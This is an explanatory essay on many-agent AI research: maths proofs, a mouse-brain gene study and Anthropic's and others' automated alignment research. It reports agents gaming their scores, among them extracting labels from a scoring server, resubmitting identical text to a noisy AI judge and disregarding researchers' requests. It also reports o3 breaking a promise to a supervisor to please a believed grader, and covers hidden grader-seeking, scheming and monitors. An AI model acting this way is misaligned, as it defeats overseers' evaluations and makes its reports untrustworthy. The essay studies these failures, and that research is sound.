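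Experts do not always agree on whether a proof is correct. In First Proof, a set of ten research problems, expert reviewers judged that OpenAI's model solved about five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's proofs. A majority vote on verdicts can still be wrong about a subtle gap in a proof. A formal proof of the right statement would remove the need for such a vote.

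### Leads from brain-cell data

In biology, nobody can confirm an explanation by running a program. In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research reported that AI agents had interpreted data from mouse brains. Scientists had disrupted 1,947 genes linked to disease and measured the effects on gene activity in about 7.7 million cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026).

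The project used 1,946 agents, almost exactly one for each disrupted gene. They analysed how cells responded and searched the scientific literature for related findings. The system then merged their work into a "reasoning graph" that links genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms. This took 32 minutes. PerturbAI estimates that people doing the steps one after another would need several months to a year, but it did not test this.

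Biologists compared a sample of the larger system's reports with reports by a single agent, without knowing which was which. They rated how novel each report was, how well the evidence supported it, how confident they were in it, and how much priority it deserved for further research. They preferred the larger system's report 75% of the time, according to *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article notes that this measures the experts' preferences, not whether the explanations are right.

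Judged by the experts' preferences, picking the best of three single-agent reports might have given about the same improvement as merging the work of nearly 2,000 agents. If the same experts had picked the best of three and ranked reports consistently, they would have preferred it to a fourth single-agent report 75% of the time, because each of the four is equally likely to be the best. The larger system may still have had other advantages, such as covering more genes.

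Only laboratory experiments can confirm the proposed explanations. The original experiment shows that disrupting a gene changes the activity of others, but usually not how it does so. To test a proposal that gene A affects a cell through gene B, biologists could disrupt both genes and see whether A's effect depends on B. They would also have to test whether a mechanism found in mice matters for human disease. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) adds that the study does not show a wider gain in scientific productivity.

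Until such tests are done, choosing which leads to pursue depends on expert ratings, which predicted results poorly in the studies of AI research ideas. A system that produces thousands of leads in half an hour can easily give laboratories more than they can test, so the accuracy of this first choice matters a lot.

### Doubts about large groups of agents

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mostly makes AI faster and helps it much less with solving harder problems. In the experiments Naam reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly with more agents and may stop altogether. Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would probably not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, but acknowledges that experimental data is scarce.

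The theory of picking the best attempt partly supports this view, because if quality is normally distributed, the best of a million attempts is only about one standard deviation better than the best of 10,000. Most of the results in OpenAI's October release also came from single agents, so a strong model can solve many open problems without a large group of agents.

One answer to Naam is that speed can produce new solutions when a strict verifier checks the attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 solves a problem, 100 attempts have a 1% chance of success and 10,000 have a 63% chance, which makes the problem solvable for a user with limited time. But this works only within a certain range of difficulty. If one attempt in a trillion succeeds, even a million attempts have a one-in-a-million chance.

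A second answer is that agents can build on each other's progress, as communicating teams did in controlled tests. But those teams had at most five agents, so the results may not hold for thousands. The Navier–Stokes run was far larger, but OpenAI did not report a run with fewer agents for comparison. Perhaps 1,000 agents would have found the same proof in a few weeks. If so, the other 9,000 mainly saved time, as Naam would expect.

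The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, is unsure how much the limits of large groups matter when the underlying models are improving so steadily. A better model raises the chance that each attempt succeeds, which can help more than adding attempts.

### Unreported failures and missing comparisons

Published cases make AI look more successful than it is. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 had only partial solutions, so up to 73% had full solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, where the researchers had to report every failure, the best model solved 3% of the problems. The two sets of problems differ in difficulty, and 36 of the 717 were posed only in 2026, but much of the gap probably exists because people rarely write papers about failed attempts.

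OpenAI did not disclose how many failures accompanied the ten results it published in August 2026, although its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged some, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. For the October release, OpenAI did publish figures on the number of problems attempted.

According to eWeek, Alpöge of Anthropic reported that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of the August results within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. This suggests that those results did not depend on special guidance from OpenAI. However, the test does not show the overall success rate, because it used only problems that another model had already solved.

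None of these reports compares picking the best attempt with voting over the same attempts. The comparison matters little in mathematics, since a vote does not produce a proof. It would be more useful in the brain-cell project, where the researchers could have asked several agents to explain the same gene's effects and counted how many proposed the same mechanism. Laboratory tests could then show whether the most common explanation, the experts' favourite or the merged report was right most often.

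## Case reports from automated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Few of its problems have answers that can be checked as strictly as a formal proof, but some have answers that can be scored by measurement. Researchers at Anthropic gave AI agents one such problem in April 2026 and ten more in August.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

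People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will then be wrong. To study this, researchers let a weak language model label training examples and train a stronger model on those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do better than its teacher instead of copying the teacher's mistakes. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

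(strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%, a method that reaches 65% scores 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the task of judging which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

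Each agent had its own workspace and chose its own ideas and experiments. The agents shared findings on a forum and could reuse each other's code. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. The server was therefore the verifier, and the final result was the best of all the methods the agents had tried.

The comparison with the two researchers is uneven, because they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and worked many more hours. Repeated scoring on the same test data also inflates the 0.97 through the winner's curse. But luck probably explains little of the gap, since the best method later scored 0.94 on a different kind of data.

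### Different starting directions

In the main run, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data or using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A second team of nine agents received no directions and soon settled on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team made much less progress, though it still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. Only one team was compared with another, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

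More detailed guidance did not help. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas were similar, and others sounded principled but failed in practice. A fixed sequence of steps made results worse, because agents ran full experiments on ideas whose basic assumptions they could have checked first with a small test.

### A winning method that takes an average

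One of the leading methods, which scored 0.93, combines picking with aggregation. It works as follows:

1. It searches the strong model's internal representations for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones, without using correct labels.
2. It gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the weak model's label.
3. It trains the strong model on these examples, then adjusts it further so that its judgments are confident and do not depend on the order of the two replies.
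4. It repeats the process with 16 random seeds, which are numbers that determine the random choices made in training.
5. It combines the 16 models' judgments by discarding the most extreme 15% at each end and averaging the rest.

The agents' search picked this method by its score, much as Netflix picked a blended entry in its contest. The method's averaging reduces errors that differ between seeds but cannot remove errors that the weak model's labels cause in all 16 models.

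### How the agents exploited the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, for example by training the same method with many random seeds, keeping the model that happened to score best and using it to train the next one.

Other agents found patterns in the maths and coding data that revealed the right labels, obtained labels without using either model, or extracted information about the labels from the scoring server. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such weaknesses beforehand, but none of them predicted these exploits. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same exploits.

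Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. The score alone would have ranked some of them highly, so the experiment needed a second verifier to check how each method worked.

### Why picking requires fresh test data

Testing the winner on fresh examples removes the winner's curse from its reported score, but the bias returns if researchers test ten finalists on those examples and report the best score.

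Testing on new examples from the same source does not expose a shortcut, because those examples usually contain the same pattern. Wen and colleagues set aside harder maths and coding questions to test whether methods generalised, but methods that relied on shortcuts did well on those too. The researchers therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

Two methods that the agents had found on the chat data were then tested on maths and code. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse on code. This method relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

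A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore does not show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences too crudely, leaving a signal too weak to correct the labels.

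### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model, and each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

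Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, a method closed some share of the gap to a perfect result, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 64%, 64% and 8% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 32%, compared with 45% for an ordinary average. A method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved, so exploiting a single benchmark is not enough.

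The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues selected and tested methods in three stages:

1. They ranked methods by the score that the agents were trying to raise.
2. Among the leaders, they chose the method that did best on another benchmark, which the agents never saw.
3. They tested this method with Petri, a tool in which an AI model holds a conversation designed to provoke the misbehaviour and then rates the worst response. They did not use these ratings to choose the method.

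The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. The chosen methods also beat it in almost every Petri test, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are stronger evidence than the score alone, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and rated the Petri conversations, so it may have overlooked the same things as the Claude agents that designed the methods.

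For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper version of the study, calls the human proposals "one-shot" because the researchers could not revise them after seeing results. It also notes that the agents' figure is the highest score among about 150 methods and is therefore too high.

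Unlike in April, different starting directions did not improve results. Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea for resisting disguised harmful requests. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better than those of teams without human ideas. This may be because all the teams had a detailed survey of published methods, which already pointed towards a good approach.

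### How much a higher score is worth

A high score on one narrow test can be nearly meaningless. Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (following instructions hidden in data that the model reads), and the winning method closed 71% of the gap there. It closed 2% and −12% of the gap on two similar benchmarks that the team had not seen.

The score was more informative with several benchmarks, but mostly at the lower end. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on four methods from different parts of the ranking for two failures. The ratings run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

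| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the ranking was about as safe as the winner. The score therefore seems good enough to reject bad methods but may not distinguish good ones from the best. Four methods per failure are too few to rule out a small benefit from picking the winner.

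The score also left out side effects, so Chen and colleagues added checks for them. In one run, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters to avoid ten failures at once. The highest score was 48.0, but the best accepted submission scored 21.6. Every submission that scored higher was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. Without that check, picking the top score would have returned a less useful model. The best accepted submission was right at the limit for refusals, as one would expect when agents search for the highest score a check allows.

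Another check could miss losses of ability because it rejected a method only if a measured ability fell by clearly more than the noise, which in practice meant more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods in the main experiment passed this check, even though the ability to follow instructions fell with every one of them, and by between 9.5 and 12 points with five.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But these figures come from the same kind of Petri ratings that guided the search, so they are weaker evidence than results from tests the agents could not optimise for.

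### Runs that gamed or outgrew their metric

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, studied what agents do during such searches. Each run had four to six Claude agents, a leaderboard based on hidden test data and about two hundred submissions. The team also copied an agent's conversation partway through, asked the copy what it was trying to achieve, and had another model rate how well the answer matched the researchers' intention. Agents can lie in these interviews, but many admitted to chasing the score.

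In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of invented concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the public test and optimised directly for the hidden one. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies of one method, hoping that one would score well by luck.

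In another run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. The first methods already reached the maximum score, so the agents designed harder tests of their own and used them to develop a method that worked. The Arcadia team considers this its most successful run by far, and a repeat went much the same way. The team suggests that the agents did better research because they could not chase the official score. They still needed a verifier, and the tests they designed served as one.

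The third task was to collect evidence for a given claim about the AI safety community and present it in a blog post, which an AI judge scored. The agents found that the judge's scores varied at random, so they kept submitting the same text until it got a high score, and the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The researchers asked them to do proper research instead, but the agents went back to raising the score, as their original instructions required. One agent started collecting new data after a restart cleared its memory of the contest, but stopped when it lost first place.

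Resubmitting identical work and keeping the highest score is a form of best-of-N that selects for noise in the verifier's scores. If the scores for one text have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 100 submissions of that text will score about 12.5 points above the text's average. A text that is really 5 points better, submitted once, would usually lose to it. A system can prevent this by averaging several scores for each distinct text, or by scoring identical submissions only once.

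### Alignment problems sorted by verifier

Some alignment problems, such as weak-to-strong supervision and reducing a known kind of misbehaviour that has good benchmarks, have a fixed score for success. Agents can make hundreds of attempts at these problems, and researchers can pick the best one, as long as they check for exploits and test the winner on new data.

For many other problems, experiments can rule out some wrong answers but not all. For example, researchers can test whether a training method makes small models more honest, but must judge whether it would do the same for a much more capable model. An interpretability tool may give consistent results without measuring what its designers think it measures. With only a partial verifier, researchers can discard some bad attempts but have less reason to trust the top-ranked one.

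Conceptual questions have no such check. They include which future dangers to prepare for, how to define honesty for an AI system, and whether a body of evidence justifies releasing a model. In a LessWrong discussion of an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research under this definition because others could test its predictions. The definition also implies that a conceptual question can become easier to settle if someone finds an experiment that bears on it.

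### Whether evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues, including Jan Leike of Anthropic, conclude that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Agents can now propose and test ideas cheaply if they have a score to optimise, so the researchers recommend that people concentrate on finding scores that agents can raise without exploiting them. Anthropic adds that making many attempts may compensate for a poor sense of which ideas are promising.

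Their own results support the first claim. The agents produced ideas easily, while the exploits and the failed transfer to code both came from limits of the evaluation. The second claim holds only where testing an idea is quick. Each method in the August study needed about half an hour of training, but some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would rule out hundreds of attempts.

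Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. The most important of these tasks is estimating whether the next AI model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. They argue that agents could produce convincing but wrong estimates even if the agents are not scheming.

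Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might, for instance, name a file "scheming_test" and so let the tested model know that it is in a test.
- Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.
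- Reviewers have less time for each result when agents produce more of them.
- Future research may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

They also show how correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, but all of them rest on one assumption about how AI models work. If the odds started even and each paper independently multiplied the odds of safety by three, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is still a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, which would make all ten papers worthless, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 20. Counting the papers as separate votes would leave out almost all of that risk.

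In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this, because releasing a dangerous model could do great harm before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is consistent with the work of Wen and colleagues, who studied a problem whose solutions could be scored and who also expect evaluation to be the hard part. The two groups disagree about whether people can build good enough evaluations for the most important questions.

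### Whether checking is easier than producing

Carlsmith (2025) thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*). Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that experiments or formal methods can check, and argues that a large amount of it would help researchers automate the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure how many an AI reviewer finds.

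Bowkis and colleagues point out that a reviewer can find planted errors and still miss the errors that matter, and nobody can measure how well it finds those without already knowing where they are.

Carlsmith's plan relies partly on the idea that checking a good answer is easier than producing it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objects that this is true in only one direction. A researcher can usually confirm an AI reviewer's report that a paper is missing an important idea, but cannot confirm a report that nothing is missing. The commenter has seen models overlook serious confusions in this way.

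Carlsmith replies that other fields have the same problem. Nobody can verify that an AI system has suggested the best possible design for a language model, but people can test whether the suggested design improves on the old one. Carlsmith sees no reason why getting good suggestions should be much harder in alignment research than elsewhere, unless an AI system deliberately withholds ideas.

Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different uses of a verifier. A reviewer picking the better of two research proposals only needs to compare them, even if both are incomplete. Someone deciding that a model is safe to release has to be confident that no serious danger has been overlooked. Another commenter notes that developers can try again after failing to make AI more capable, but may not be able to recover from failing to make it safe.

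### Models that learn to please their grader

The theory of best-of-N often treats a verifier's mistakes as random, but agents that try to work out what the verifier rewards can make those mistakes much more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training teaches models to do this. They explain that it is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want.

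They separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy does what it believes the grader wants, the model is following the grader.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task.

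| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the same pattern appeared with harmless choices of coding style. When the conflict was between users and company leaders, with no grader involved, later training made little difference. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party in most tests.

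These versions of o3 were not released, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The method also relies on models believing false documents. The study is therefore better evidence that training can produce this tendency than of how strong the tendency is in current models.

A verifier's false acceptance rate depends partly on the model it judges. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 83% of the accepted attempts are correct. If the model has learned which flaws the verifier overlooks, the same verifier might accept half of the wrong attempts, and only 33% of the accepted attempts would be correct.

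Agreement among copies of the model would not reveal the problem, because the copies have learned the same things about the grader. In the promise test, a majority vote among many runs of the later version would favour breaking the promise under one belief about the grader and keeping it under the other. Both majorities would be large, and the tally would not show that the belief had decided the vote. A copy used as the judge has the same weakness, since it may approve whatever it expects a grader to reward.

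Researchers can learn more by changing the conditions than by adding votes. They can compare how agents behave when they hold different beliefs about the grading, as Højmark and colleagues did, or check finished work in ways the agents did not expect. They can also read the agents' reasoning. In the August study, an AI monitor that did this found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

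But this monitoring works only if the agents write down what they are doing. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents in the August study. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was taking a grader into account, even when neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one.
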